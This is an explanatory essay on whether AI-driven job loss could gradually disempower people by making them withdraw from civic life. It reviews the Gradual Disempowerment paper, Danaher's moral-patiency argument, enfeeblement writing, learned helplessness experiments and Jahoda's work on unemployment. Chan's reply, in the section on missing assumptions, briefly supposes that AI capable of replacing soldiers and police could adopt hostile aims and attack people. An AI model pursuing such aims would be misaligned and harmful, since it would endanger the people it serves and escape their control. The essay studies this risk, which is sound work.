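# Psychological withdrawal after job loss as a route to gradual human disempowerment

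## What does it mean for job loss to disempower people through withdrawal?

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them, without a sudden takeover. The best-known account is about what institutions will do once they can manage without human workers. But people could also lose influence by withdrawing. If AI takes over most paid work, those who lose their place in the economy may become demoralized and stop trying to influence anything, and so lose control over their society even though they can still vote and protest. The philosopher John Danaher, among others, has argued that automation could make people more passive. Whether it would is a question of both psychology and politics, and most of the evidence comes from people who lost jobs long before AI could do them.

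*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term. It asks why large systems such as markets and governments serve people tolerably well. People influence these systems explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. The paper suggests that an implicit influence probably matters more, which is that these systems run on human labour and thought. Firms have to pay workers, who then spend their wages on things they want. Governments have to keep citizens educated and reasonably cooperative, because citizens work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and because soldiers and officials can refuse orders. In the United States, wages and other pay for labour have made up about 60 percent of national output for over a century. No economy or state has ever run without people, so nobody has seen what happens when that dependence ends.

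AI could end firms' and governments' dependence on human workers. Firms that insist on human decision-makers would lose ground to firms that do not, and governments would come to rely on the profits of AI companies instead of taxes on wages. Each loss of human influence would make the next one easier, since economic power brings political influence. In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, "relative disempowerment", people stay comfortable, perhaps on redistributed income, but no longer make the decisions. In the harsher one, "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to obtain food, land and energy in an economy no longer organized around their needs. Neither outcome requires an AI system to rebel. Kulveit and colleagues call the possible result an existential catastrophe because they expect it to be permanent.

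### Two routes from lost jobs to lost influence

The argument so far is that people lose leverage when institutions no longer need their labour, taxes or military service, and those institutions then stop responding to them. Withdrawal is a lasting drop in a person's effort to shape their own life or public affairs, even though they still have the means to do so.

Loss of leverage and withdrawal can each happen without the other. Suppose a port automates its cranes. The dockers' union used to win good terms because a strike stopped the ships. Now the ships keep moving during a strike, so the dockers have lost their leverage, even though every member still comes to meetings and stands on the picket line. Suppose instead that a town's largest factory closes. The town council still depends on the residents' votes and property taxes, and it would probably change an unpopular plan if fifty people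 turned up to object. The residents still have leverage, but nobody turns up, because the people who used to object have withdrawn after deciding that they are no use to anyone.

The two cases differ in whether the institution would respond if people tried to influence it. Roughly, influence is *p* × *r*, where *p* is the share of people who take part and *r* is how much institutions respond to each of them. Withdrawal lowers *p*, and loss of leverage lowers *r*. The formula is too simple because *p* and *r* affect each other. Politicians risk little by neglecting groups that do not vote. And people who find that protest changes nothing have good reason to stay home. Their passivity is then a result of lost leverage, and raising their morale would only send them back to ineffective protest.

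David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, expects many jobless citizens to become "full-time activists" rather than withdraw. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". If people's only income were a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, he thinks lobbying for a bigger payment would be their one way to get ahead. In the published highlights of the interview, he argues that a state can tolerate people blocking roads while most of them have jobs to go to, but would crack down if 30 or 40 percent of the population were free all day. People would then lose their political freedom partly because they were too active. He also remarks that, from the state's point of view, the best an unemployed citizen can do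 is leave everything alone. If he is right, a government would not need to repress a population that had withdrawn.

Kulveit and colleagues barely discuss psychology in their 2025 paper. They argue that people would fail to notice and stop the process because pressure in one system spills over into the others, not because of despair. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for instance, will also spend money on shaping law and public opinion. They do warn that AI-driven content could turn people into "passive consumers of culture", but through manipulation, which would reach people with jobs as easily as people without. They also observe that citizens who pay no taxes engage less in politics, as in states that live on oil revenue, but the cause there is fiscal.

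Their closest idea to withdrawal is "anticipatory disinvestment". Once people expect a task to be automated, they have less reason to learn it and firms have less reason to teach it. A student who expects AI to do all translation stops studying languages, and an accounting firm stops training juniors. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation even more attractive. This cycle can begin before anyone has lost a job. It differs from withdrawal because nobody needs to be unhappy for it to happen, since everyone is making a sensible calculation. But it could have some of the same consequences. If few people have learned accounting, law or programming, few can check on a government or an AI system, even if many others want to.

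The withdrawal claim therefore adds to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, which could be right even if the withdrawal claim were wrong. The addition would mostly be about timing. People lose leverage only as AI replaces them. For some years before that, workers could still strike to some effect and voters could still remove a government. If many people gave up during those years, they would miss the period when resistance might have worked.

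The remedies also differ. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, jesswhittles points out that proposals such as basic income address how people without jobs would get money to live, which is a very different question from how they would keep any power. Withdrawal raises the further question of whether people who had both money and formal power would use that power.

### The four links

For job loss to disempower people through withdrawal, four things have to be true:

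1. AI removes people's economic roles durably.
2. Losing those roles demoralizes them.
3. Demoralized people take less part in civic life: voting, joining parties, unions or associations, protesting, standing for office, following public affairs.
4. Lower participation weakens oversight capacity, meaning a society's practical ability to notice what powerful institutions and AI systems are doing, to object, and to change it, and the damage is hard to reverse.

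The history of technology is evidence against the claim that roles disappear for good, because weaving machines and calculators took over narrow tasks and people moved into other work. Kulveit and colleagues accept that history but argue that AI could compete with people across nearly all mental work, including whatever work they might move into. Duvenaud also concedes that, by the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, so in theory somebody would always hire humans at some wage. But he argues that employing a slow and unreliable human may be more trouble than the work is worth. The claim of permanent loss would fail if most people displaced by AI found comparable jobs within a few years. A rise in unemployment that faded with the next economic upswing would not be enough to support it.

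Demoralization here means hopelessness, a feeling of incompetence and a loss of purpose, which a person can suffer without being clinically depressed. If people feel no worse after losing work than before, or if they recover while still out of work, then job loss does not cause lasting demoralization. The claim that job loss disempowers people through withdrawal would also be weaker if all of the harm came from lost income, because a government could then prevent it with money and the loss of the role itself would hardly matter.

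The claim that low spirits lead to low participation faces the most direct opposition. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as "relatively static onlookers" and leave out collective action and conflict. He expects some displaced groups to organize, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and he notes that the workers whom AI threatens are often skilled professionals who may be better placed to do so. American screenwriters have already gone on strike over the use of AI. Jedlička also grants that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect and that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. His objection is a bigger problem for the withdrawal claim than for the paper he criticizes, by Kulveit and colleagues, who think a state with AI-run police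 and surveillance could contain angry crowds. The withdrawal claim fails at this step if people who lose work vote, march and join organizations at least as much as before, even if they are all miserable.

A fairly small number of people do much of the work of oversight: judges, auditors, journalists, union officials and opposition politicians. If they do their jobs equally well at high and low turnout, a fall in mass participation could be regrettable but leave oversight intact. Whether the fall can be reversed matters just as much. If participation declines for twenty years and then recovers when a scandal rouses the public, the country has been harmed, but its people have not been permanently disempowered. Supporting the claim would require evidence that something does not recover, such as local organizations, political habits or the skills that anticipatory disinvestment erodes.

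All four links have to hold for the same people. National averages could show low morale alongside low turnout without any connection between the two, for example if the demoralized people were former miners who still voted and the nonvoters were students in good spirits. The effect also shrinks with each link. Suppose job loss demoralized half of the people it hit, and demoralization stopped one in ten of those from voting. Turnout among people who had lost their jobs would fall by five percentage points, and turnout in the whole country by far less.

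### Telling selection from causation

Unemployed people vote less than employed people almost everywhere researchers have looked. This is weak evidence that unemployment stops people from voting, because the two groups already differed before the job loss (a selection effect). Young people and people with little schooling are more likely to lose their jobs, and they are less likely to vote even when employed.

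*From Layoffs to Ballot Boxes* (Grøtting, 2024), a Norwegian master's thesis, reports that turnout in Norway's 2019 local elections was 25 percentage points lower among the unemployed than among the employed. This is a cross-sectional comparison, meaning that it compares different people at one moment. It doesn't establish that losing a job makes a person 25 points less likely to vote, because the two groups may differ in other ways that affect turnout. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people of the same age, sex, education, income and municipality, but they can't do the same for traits that election registers don't record, such as conscientiousness or a difficult childhood.

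The next step is to follow the same people through several elections, in what researchers call a panel. Grøtting used official records on 977,404 Norwegians aged 25 to 62 in the elections of 2015, 2017 and 2019. In simplified form, her model is

*vote*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *b* × *unemployed*ᵢₜ + *d*ₜ + *error*ᵢₜ

where *i* is a person and *t* an election. The term *a*ᵢ is that person's own usual tendency to vote, and it absorbs everything about them that stays the same, recorded or not. The term *d*ₜ absorbs whatever raised or lowered turnout for everybody in that election. The effect of unemployment, *b*, then comes only from people whose employment status changed, each compared with their own past self. Grøtting had expected *b* to be negative. She found that people were 2.1 points *more* likely to vote when they were unemployed in the month of the election. On her estimate, the whole of the 25-point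 gap was selection.

The direction of the effect is unsettled, because British and Swedish studies find the opposite of Grøtting's Norwegian result. *Doubly disadvantaged* (2023), which used British surveys that followed the same people between 1991 and 2020, found that unemployment lowered turnout by about 5 percent of a standard deviation, or roughly two percentage points if three quarters of people vote. Grøtting cites Swedish and British estimates of a 1.5 to 3 point drop. In all of these studies, including hers, the effect is a small fraction of the raw gap.

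Following the same people over time controls for whatever is constant about them, but not for other things that changed when they lost the job. An illness or a divorce, for example, might lead someone to lose both their work and their interest in politics. In panel surveys, people also drop out, misremember, or claim to have voted when they did not. Population registers avoid these problems because they record who actually voted, and monthly registers can also show whether a person lost the job before or after the election, which yearly data cannot. However, registers don't record hope or purpose, so researchers can use Grøtting's data to test whether job loss changes turnout, but not whether demoralization does. To test that, they need surveys that ask people how they feel, despite the faults of surveys.

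A randomised experiment would be the cleanest test, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average, but it would be unethical to take away people's jobs at random. Researchers come closest when they study plant closures, in which workers lose their jobs regardless of individual merit. They can also run experiments on parts of the chain from job loss to disempowerment, such as giving money to some people and not others, or giving volunteers in a laboratory problems that they cannot solve. These experiments establish cause well, but they are usually small and last only months. Another limit is harder to overcome, which is that nearly all of this research, including studies based on registers, covers people who lost their jobs in societies where most adults still had one. Someone out of work among working neighbours may feel more ashamed than someone whose whole street is out of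 work, but may also have better reason to expect another job.

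## Who has argued that people without work will become passive?

John Danaher, who works on law and philosophy at the National University of Ireland, Galway, has set out the argument most carefully. His paper *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* begins with two satires. In an episode of the cartoon *Futurama*, a teenager gets a robot girlfriend and loses interest in jobs, neighbours and everything else. In the film *WALL-E*, helpful robots run a spaceship while the passengers grow fat in motorized chairs. Danaher uses these stories because the people in them become passive even though the robots mean no harm. He doesn't take either story as a forecast.

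His own argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If something suppresses people's moral agency and makes them more like moral patients, it endangers values on which liberal democracies rest.
2. Robotics and AI are likely to do this.
3. So robotics and AI are likely to endanger those values.

A moral agent can form goals, act on them and take responsibility for the result. A moral patient can suffer or benefit, so others have duties towards it, but it does not set moral goals of its own. Most philosophers treat these as statuses that a being either has or lacks, in which case no machine could turn a healthy adult into a mere patient. Danaher replies that people keep the status of agent but exercise it to varying degrees. He compares agency to a muscle that wastes away without exercise. A student who reads an argument for giving to charity, checks it, and reorganizes her life around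 it is using her agency fully. If she became seriously ill, she might mostly receive care from others.

The first premise matters here because Danaher thinks that if people rarely run their own lives, the rights that protect their freedom will come to seem less important. He says liberal states protect those rights on the assumption that people can run their own lives.

For his second premise, Danaher has to show that people would lose most of their outlets for agency at once, because someone who loses only one, such as driving when cars drive themselves, can put the effort into something else. He starts with unemployment, since work lets people meet others' needs, support their families, develop virtues and often find meaning. He expects a massive fall in the number of workers, because machines are cheaper and tireless and will improve faster than people can retrain. In a later interview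 with the podcaster Sean Carroll (2020), he cited research on American companies from 1990 to 2007 in which each robot displaced three to six workers, with a net loss of jobs even after counting other industries. A basic income would replace the wages, but Danaher calls it "agency-denying" in some ways, because people would receive a benefit instead of producing something worth paying for.

Danaher agrees that work makes many people miserable and that losing it might free them for better things, so he considers what they might turn to instead. One possibility is politics, but he expects algorithms to take over much of the work of government. Although officials would still make the final decisions, perhaps with better information than before, he argues that a welfare officer who refuses a claim because a program flagged it as fraud, without understanding why, is only a "rubber stamp". In private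 life, apps already choose people's dates and keep reminding them to exercise. Danaher fears that people will hand over the hard thinking there too, and lose occasions for courage and perseverance. He says none of this is inevitable and hopes his warning will help prevent it, but he thinks profit, efficiency and human psychology all encourage it.

The step about politics is weaker than it looks because Danaher explains how officials lose discretion, but not why citizens with free time would stop objecting. A warehouse worker who loses his job would not have decided welfare claims anyway. He could vote, join a claimants' group or campaign against the fraud program, and he can still do all of these after the government installs it. Only Danaher's point about private life describes withdrawal in the strict sense, where people stop doing something they could still do. The people he describes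 become passive because they are comfortable and well looked after, and his argument doesn't require them to be unhappy.

### Chan's two missing assumptions

Chan (2020) replied in *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity* that Danaher's argument needs two undefended assumptions. One is that AI will be friendly or at least neutral. Machines that could replace every worker could also replace police officers and soldiers, so they could attack people. If they did, people would either die or fight back, and fighting back is a vigorous use of moral agency. Danaher had tried to avoid speculating about very powerful AI, but Chan doubted that he could, because an AI flexible enough to replace managers and political leaders might also be flexible enough to adopt aims hostile to humans.

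This is a fair point about Danaher's paper, but it barely weakens the withdrawal claim, which only concerns what people would do if AI did not attack them. The idea behind the point is a bigger problem for the claim, because if threats rouse people, a mass layoff might too, whether or not AI is hostile.

The other assumption is that most people will give in to the temptation to let AI run their private lives. Chan points out that Danaher shows only that the temptation exists. He argues against the assumption by citing Robert Nozick's experience machine, a 1974 thought experiment about a machine that would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life. Many readers say they would refuse to plug in, because they want to live their own lives and be a certain kind of person. Chan concedes that people who intend to resist may still give in, but he puts the burden of proof on Danaher.

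Chan is right about the burden of proof, but Nozick's machine is a poor guide to what people will do with an AI assistant. Nozick asks people to make one enormous decision, and its size puts them off. People would come to rely on AI through what *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes as countless small decisions to delegate, each of which seems sensible. Someone might sincerely refuse the machine and still let an assistant plan his week, then answer his friends, then tell him how to vote.

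### Lost skill

AI risk researchers usually call the danger "enfeeblement". The computer scientist Stuart Russell used the word for a future in which people forget how to run their own civilization and become passengers on a cruise ship run by machines. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) used it more broadly, for people becoming physically or mentally weaker because of AI, and recommended tracking literacy, numeracy, attention span and working memory to detect any decline.

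Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, link enfeeblement to job loss. As AI gets faster and cheaper, they argue, organizations hand control to it in order to keep up. The people they replace struggle to re-enter automated industries and then have little incentive to gain knowledge or skills. Know-how erodes, and humanity eventually loses the ability to govern itself. The cause is lost skill, much as in the disinvestment in training that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

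Hendrycks and Mazeika list enfeeblement among "speculative" hazards and offer no evidence that people who lose their jobs would stop learning. The inference holds for skills that people learn mainly to earn a living, but it is less obvious for political knowledge, which most people have never earned money from. Someone whose whole income comes from the state arguably has more reason to understand the state's budget than someone on a salary.

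Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, combines comfort with lost skill. He builds on the idea of gradual disempowerment but supposes that AI acts in people's best interests. He makes four assumptions:

- People have autonomy, and no reward can make up for losing it.
- AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
- People will hand over decisions until it becomes illogical to decide for themselves and get worse results.
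- Institutions will then resist human decisions, because AI makes better ones.

Krook's best example is driving. He cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Those figures make it hard to defend a right to drive. But a car built to prevent harm might also refuse to take you to your best friend's birthday party on a wet night, which would keep you safer but let somebody else decide how you spend the evening.

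He expects people to lose the ability to decide once they stop practising. His evidence includes a survey by Microsoft researchers of 319 people who use generative AI at work, in which those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The result is suggestive, but it relies on people's descriptions of their own effort. It does not show that they had lost the ability to think critically when they needed to, and all of them had jobs.

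Krook compares the outcome to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over someone's money and life. His example is the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her affairs from 2008 to 2021. It's an odd example for an argument about passivity, because Spears still wanted to regain control. She kept performing, her fans campaigned for her, she told a judge that she wanted her life back, and the arrangement ended. Krook first calls the decline of autonomy "irrevocable", but the lesson he draws from Spears is only that people may need a long time to recover their skills.

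Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that Russell and others have misidentified the main loss, which would be people's capacity to care about things. Rousse treats this capacity as a set of skills that need practice. One is putting a vague unease into words. Coining the phrase "sexual harassment", for example, helped women recognize a common mistreatment and organize against it. Rousse fears that if AI drafts people's complaints and arguments for them, they will stop working out what they object to. Another skill is making requests and promises and holding each other to them, which AI agents could take over along with scheduling. Eventually, nothing would really matter to people. This is close to demoralization, but in Rousse's account it comes from convenience and could happen even to people who keep their jobs. Rousse's case is philosophical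 and includes no measurements of whether people who use AI care less.

### Despair, and why the cause matters

Despair is probably the most familiar explanation of why someone out of work might give up, but none of these authors relies on it. Small Wars Journal's opinion article *The Grievance Economy* (2026) does. It warns that people who lose jobs to AI lose status, routine and belonging as well as income, and that their hopelessness turns into a belief that the system is rigged. It presents China's "lying flat" movement, in which young people reject the struggle for success, as a preview. That movement appeared in 2021, two years before youth unemployment there reached a record 21.3 percent. But the article predicts both civic withdrawal and radicalization from the same despair, and unless it can specify who will do which, almost any behaviour by the unemployed would confirm it.

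Writers on AI risk often treat these causes as one. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of risks drawn from earlier studies, puts "feeling disempowered" and "becoming cognitively enfeebled" under the same heading, though they are different problems. A translator who has lost her job to AI might live in a city that is about to buy a surveillance system. If she has despaired, she reads about the plan, dislikes it, and assumes nobody would listen to her. If she is comfortable, she never reads about it. If she has lost the relevant skills, or never learned them, she wants to object but can't understand the contract.

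Researchers could distinguish passivity caused by despair, comfort and loss of skill. Despair should be worse among people who have lost jobs than among those who have kept them, and it should show up in surveys of mood. Money alone might not relieve it. If comfort is the cause, passive people should say they are content, and people with jobs who use the same AI services should become passive too. A cut in income might make them more active. Loss of skill should appear slowly, perhaps most clearly in a generation that never learned the skills, and new jobs would not reverse it without years of training. Strictly speaking, it is not withdrawal, because people lack the skills to take part.

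Krook's and Rousse's arguments would also apply to a society where everyone still had a job. If the danger comes from comfort rather than unemployment, the number of jobs lost is a poor measure of it.

### The case for leisure

John Maynard Keynes gave the best-known hopeful account of life without work in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that living standards in advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century and that people might share the remaining work in fifteen-hour weeks. They could then learn to live "wisely and agreeably and well". He also thought it would remain reasonable to pursue economic gain for others after it had stopped being reasonable for oneself, so people could still be public-spirited.

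Keynes was more worried about leisure than his reputation suggests. He expected it to cause something like a general "nervous breakdown", because people had been "trained too long to strive and not to enjoy". He thought this had already begun among well-off wives whose wealth had taken away their traditional tasks. He also thought that most rich people with an income but no "associations or duties or ties" had failed badly at leisure. He was sure that everyone else would do better with a little experience, but he did not say why. The age of leisure he predicted never came, and Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* judges his prediction "far off the mark", so his views on how people would handle leisure have not been properly tested.

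Danaher has also made the case for leisure, in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019). He argues that work is structurally bad even for people who enjoy their jobs, because it puts them under the arbitrary power of employers, grows more precarious, and takes over their time and thoughts. He would have people withdraw into games, which he defines broadly as difficult activities that serve no larger purpose, such as chess or making a table by hand when a machine could make it faster. People could master a craft for its own sake, see more of their friends and families, and have more time for politics, as the leisured classes of Greece and Rome did. He cites Bertrand Russell, who credited the leisured classes with the advances of civilization and wanted everyone to have such leisure.

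The promise about politics fits badly with the rest of the proposal. Danaher would leave the reduction of inequality and suffering largely to machines, though these are much of what politics is about. The leisured citizens of Athens also governed the city, so they had a reason to take part in politics. Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, still counts being turned into moral patients among the threats from automation, yet prefers a retreat into virtual worlds. He believes such worlds allow "the highest expressions of human agency" (quoted in Vector's review of the book). That may be true for the players, but a population of contented, skilful players could lose control of its government just as easily as a miserable one.

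Jean-Philippe Deranty, a philosopher at Macquarie University, says in Farsight's *Why We Shouldn't Wish Work Away* that work binds communities together. If he is right, people without work would have fewer ready-made groups in which to use their free time. A union, for example, could no longer recruit in the canteen and would have to find members elsewhere.

Optimists assume that much of the effort people used to put into their jobs will go into crafts, friendships and public life, while pessimists assume it will disappear. They support these expectations with films, thought experiments, a pop star's court case and the habits of the rich. Danaher mentions trials of basic income in which people did not become idle, but he admits that "we cannot run the exact experiment just yet". None of these authors follows people who have lost their jobs to find out whether they then try less hard to influence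 anything.

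## Why might losing work make a person give up?

Psychologists have two main explanations for why someone might give up after losing a job. One is that the person comes to expect that nothing they do will help. The other is that jobs give people things they need to function, such as company and a daily routine, and that few people can provide these for themselves. The two explanations lead to different predictions about people displaced by AI and suggest different remedies.

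### Learned helplessness

Learned helplessness is passivity that follows uncontrollable harm and carries over to situations one could control. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, demonstrated it with three groups of eight dogs. They strapped each dog in the first group into a harness and gave it 64 electric shocks, each of which it could end by pressing a panel with its head. The second group received equally long shocks in the same harness, but pressing the panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks at this stage. A day later, they put every dog in a box with two compartments, where it could escape a shock by jumping over a shoulder-high barrier.

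The dogs that had controlled the shocks in the harness failed to escape from the box in an average of 2.6 of ten trials, about the same as the 2.3 for dogs that had not been shocked before. The dogs that had lacked control in the harness failed in an average of 7.3, and six of those eight dogs failed in at least nine. Both harness groups had received the same amount of shock, so pain alone could not explain the difference between them.

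Seligman and Maier's explanation depends on an exact definition of control. An animal has control if, for at least one thing it can do,

*P*(relief | it acts) ≠ *P*(relief | it does not act)

where *P* is a probability. If the two probabilities are equal for every possible action, nothing the animal does matters. Seligman and Maier argued that the dogs in the second group learned this in the harness and expected it to be true in the box as well, so they had little reason to try. Some of them did jump and escape once or twice, then went back to enduring the shocks. The earlier lesson had apparently made it harder for them to notice that jumping worked.

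Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, repeated the experiment with 96 students and a loud tone. One group could stop the tone by pressing a button, a second group had a button that did nothing, and a third skipped this stage. All the students then had to stop the tone by sliding a knob. Those whose button had done nothing failed in more than half of the trials, compared with 13 percent for those with a working button and 11 percent for those who had skipped the first stage. The comparison was flawed because students with the useless button had also heard more noise, about five seconds per trial compared with 1.4 for those with a working button, but both groups rated the tone as equally unpleasant.

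Hiroto also told half of the students that stopping the tone with the knob depended on their skill, and the other half that it was a guessing game. The students who thought they were guessing responded more slowly, whatever had happened with their button. People may therefore try less hard because of what others tell them about their chances, even if they haven't failed at anything yet. This could include workers who hear forecasts about AI before it takes anyone's job.

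In 2016, after decades of research on the brains of rats, Maier and Seligman reversed their theory. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) sets out the evidence. Prolonged shock activates brainstem cells that release serotonin, which makes the animal passive and fearful. If a rat discovers that turning a wheel ends the shock, part of its prefrontal cortex detects the connection and quiets those cells. When researchers switched off this prefrontal region, rats that could end the shocks still turned the wheel, but afterwards they were as passive as rats that had lacked control. Rats that had no control later escaped normally if researchers had activated the region during the shocks. In the revised theory, passivity is the unlearned, default response to prolonged harm, and an animal can learn that it has control.

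On the original theory, an accountant who loses his job to AI becomes passive because he learns that effort is useless, for example by sending out two hundred applications and hearing nothing. On the revised theory, prolonged hardship is enough to make him passive unless he finds something that works. Past experience of control should also protect him. Baratta and colleagues describe rats that learned to end shocks in adolescence and still resisted the effects of uncontrollable shock eight weeks later, as adults. By analogy, someone who has solved difficult problems at work for thirty years may be harder to discourage than a graduate who never found a first job. If AI mainly closes off entry-level jobs, it could keep the people with the least protection out of work.

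The revision also suggests that people can recover if they gain control over something else. *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli* (2021), a brain-imaging study, found some support for this. Volunteers tried less hard to avoid an unpleasant sound after a series of sounds they could not control, but tried again once they had control in a new setting. An unemployed person who helped a tenants' group win a rent dispute might also regain some confidence. The details of the rat research do not apply easily to people, however. Control protected male rats but not female ones, which learned to turn the wheel equally well but apparently did so out of habit, without tracking what the action achieved.

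### What people blame

People who fail usually ask why, and Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, argued that the answer determines how far their helplessness spreads and how long it lasts. They classified attributions, the causes people assign to a misfortune, along three dimensions:

- **Internal or external.** A student who fails an exam that her classmates passed will probably blame herself. If they all failed, she will blame the exam.
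- **Stable or unstable.** Lack of talent will still be there at the next exam, but exhaustion may not.
- **Global or specific.** Lack of intelligence affects every subject, whereas a weakness in mathematics affects only one.

Internal attributions lower self-esteem, stable ones prolong helplessness, and global ones extend it to more areas of life. Abramson and colleagues give the example of an accountant who has lost his job. If his helplessness is global, he stops looking for work, puts off his tax return, neglects his children and avoids his friends. If it is specific, he still can't face the tax return or the job search, but he remains a good father and goes to parties.

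Suppose this accountant lost his job because a machine does it better. Whether he blames himself should depend on the people he compares himself with. Abramson and colleagues call them "relevant others", and point out that a struggling mathematics student takes no comfort from the fact that most people can't do topology. The accountant has no particular reason to feel inferior if AI has replaced nearly every accountant he knows, but he does if a former colleague kept her job by learning to supervise the software. So shame should be worst early on, when only some people in an occupation have lost their jobs, and ease as more do.

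An accountant who blames AI for losing his job may still give up. Abramson and colleagues describe a father who does everything he can for a child with leukemia, which was then incurable. He eventually gives up because he believes nobody could save the child, but he doesn't think less of himself. The cause of the accountant's job loss also looks stable, because AI keeps improving, whereas a recession ends. He could retrain if the software did only tax returns, but if it also does whatever he would retrain for, the cause is global. Abramson's theory then implies that he will be passive for a long time and about many kinds of work, without feeling that he has failed.

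*Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) found that people generally prefer workers to be replaced by other humans, but would rather lose their own job to a robot. Losing it to a robot threatens their sense of self less, though they see it as a greater threat to their economic future. Rotterdam School of Management, where Fuchs used to teach, reported that people realise the gap in ability between themselves and robots may be permanent, which in Abramson's terms is a stable attribution. These findings concern the prospect of replacement and don't show how hard people try afterwards. In a 2019 statement from the Technical University of Munich, Fuchs conjectured that employee representatives might react less strongly to job losses blamed on automation than to losses from outsourcing. If he is right, people who do not blame themselves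 could still resist less.

The experiments disagree about whether blaming something external helps people keep trying. In *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure*, Klein, Fencil-Morse and Seligman (1976) gave students unsolvable problems and then tested them on anagrams. Depressed students did much better if they blamed the difficulty of the problems rather than their own incompetence. But Abramson and colleagues report that students who were not depressed did poorly whichever they blamed. So for most people, blaming AI may protect their self-esteem without restoring their effort.

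A global attribution about work also need not extend to politics. The accountant may believe that AI will outperform him in every job he could apply for, but his vote counts as much as it did before. He would give up on politics only if he also held some other belief, for example that the government now listens only to AI companies. If he were right about that, the underlying problem would be lost leverage over the government.

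People can become helpless without suffering misfortune. Abramson and colleagues imagine people who receive $1,000 a month from a trust fund whatever they do. They may stop trying to influence the payments, and they might be slow to learn if the money later came to depend on their actions, but they aren't sad about it. This resembles Danaher's comfortable passivity, although the example concerns only efforts to affect the payments, and a recipient could still be active in other areas, such as local politics.

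### What a job provides besides pay

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda thought that unemployment harms people even if they don't conclude that effort is useless. She had helped to study Marienthal, an Austrian village that lost its textile factory in the Great Depression. She later argued that besides their obvious, or "manifest", function of providing income, jobs have five "latent" functions, or unintended benefits: time structure, social contact, collective purpose, status and activity.

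Jahoda did not think people could easily find these benefits of work elsewhere. Schools and then employers organize people's time from early childhood, so many never learn to do it themselves, and free time becomes what the Marienthal researchers called a "tragic gift". Jahoda also believed that people tend towards idleness unless somebody else sets them goals. Hobbies and volunteering provide some of the same benefits, but she thought they seldom provide enough of them or do so regularly enough. On this theory, the accountant will deteriorate because his days have no structure and nobody needs him, even if he receives money to replace his wages. It makes no difference whether he lost his job to a machine, a rival or a recession, or whom he blames for it.

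David Fryer, another psychologist, objected that Jahoda overstated how much people depend on institutions such as employers to organize their lives. He saw people as agents who make plans and try to carry them out. He thought unemployment harms them mainly because poverty and an uncertain future block those plans. A man who can't afford the train fare stops visiting his friends, and one who may have to move next year doesn't join the school board. If Fryer is right, displaced people with a secure and adequate income should mostly find things to do. An income that the government might cut next year would help them less, because they couldn't plan around it.

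In the largest test of Jahoda's theory, *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023) combined the results of 106 earlier studies. They compared employed and unemployed people on each function, then calculated how closely each function was related to mental health when the other five were held constant.

| Function | What it means | Gap between employed and unemployed | Weight for mental health |
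|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Other people value you | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Income (manifest) | You can pay your way | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Time structure | Your days and weeks have a regular shape | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Activity | You have things you must do | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Collective purpose | You are useful to others | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Social contact | You regularly meet people outside your family | 0.39 | 0.05 |

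The gaps are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically differ from one another. A weight of 0.20 means that people who score one standard deviation higher on that function score 0.20 of a standard deviation higher on mental health. Money has the largest weight, which contradicts Jahoda's belief that modern welfare states had made financial hardship a minor cause of distress. The weights for purpose, time structure and status are not much smaller.

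Multiplying each gap by its weight gives a rough estimate that income accounts for a little under a third of the harm and the five latent functions together account for the rest. This is limited evidence for Jahoda because the weights come from correlations and may not measure causes. Depression, for example, may make it harder for people to structure their days. Fryer's objection also applies, because if poverty keeps someone from seeing friends, the calculation attributes part of the harm to lost social contact when the cause was lack of money. Income's true share could therefore be considerably larger than a third. All six functions together explain only 19 percent of the variation in mental health.

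Retired people are a useful comparison because they also have no job. Paul and colleagues found that retirees lacked the latent functions about as much as unemployed people did, and had even less social contact. But their status was almost as high as that of employed people, and they were much better off financially than the unemployed. The loss of status, which is the largest gap in the table, therefore seems to come from the stigma of unemployment rather than from not having a job. If AI put most adults out of work, that stigma might fade. Retirees are also evidence against a simple link between lacking the latent functions and withdrawing from politics, since older people in most democracies vote more than young people do.

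Homemakers did not differ significantly from employed people on any of the functions, and students differed only slightly. Paul and colleagues suggest that this is because both groups depend on employment indirectly, since students are preparing for jobs and many parents at home are on leave from one. They may be right, but this explanation was offered after the fact to reconcile Jahoda's theory with a result that fits it poorly. A society without much paid work could rely on study and family life if they provide structure and purpose independently of jobs, but if they do so only because people expect to start or return to a job, they would lose much of their value as jobs disappeared and people needed them more.

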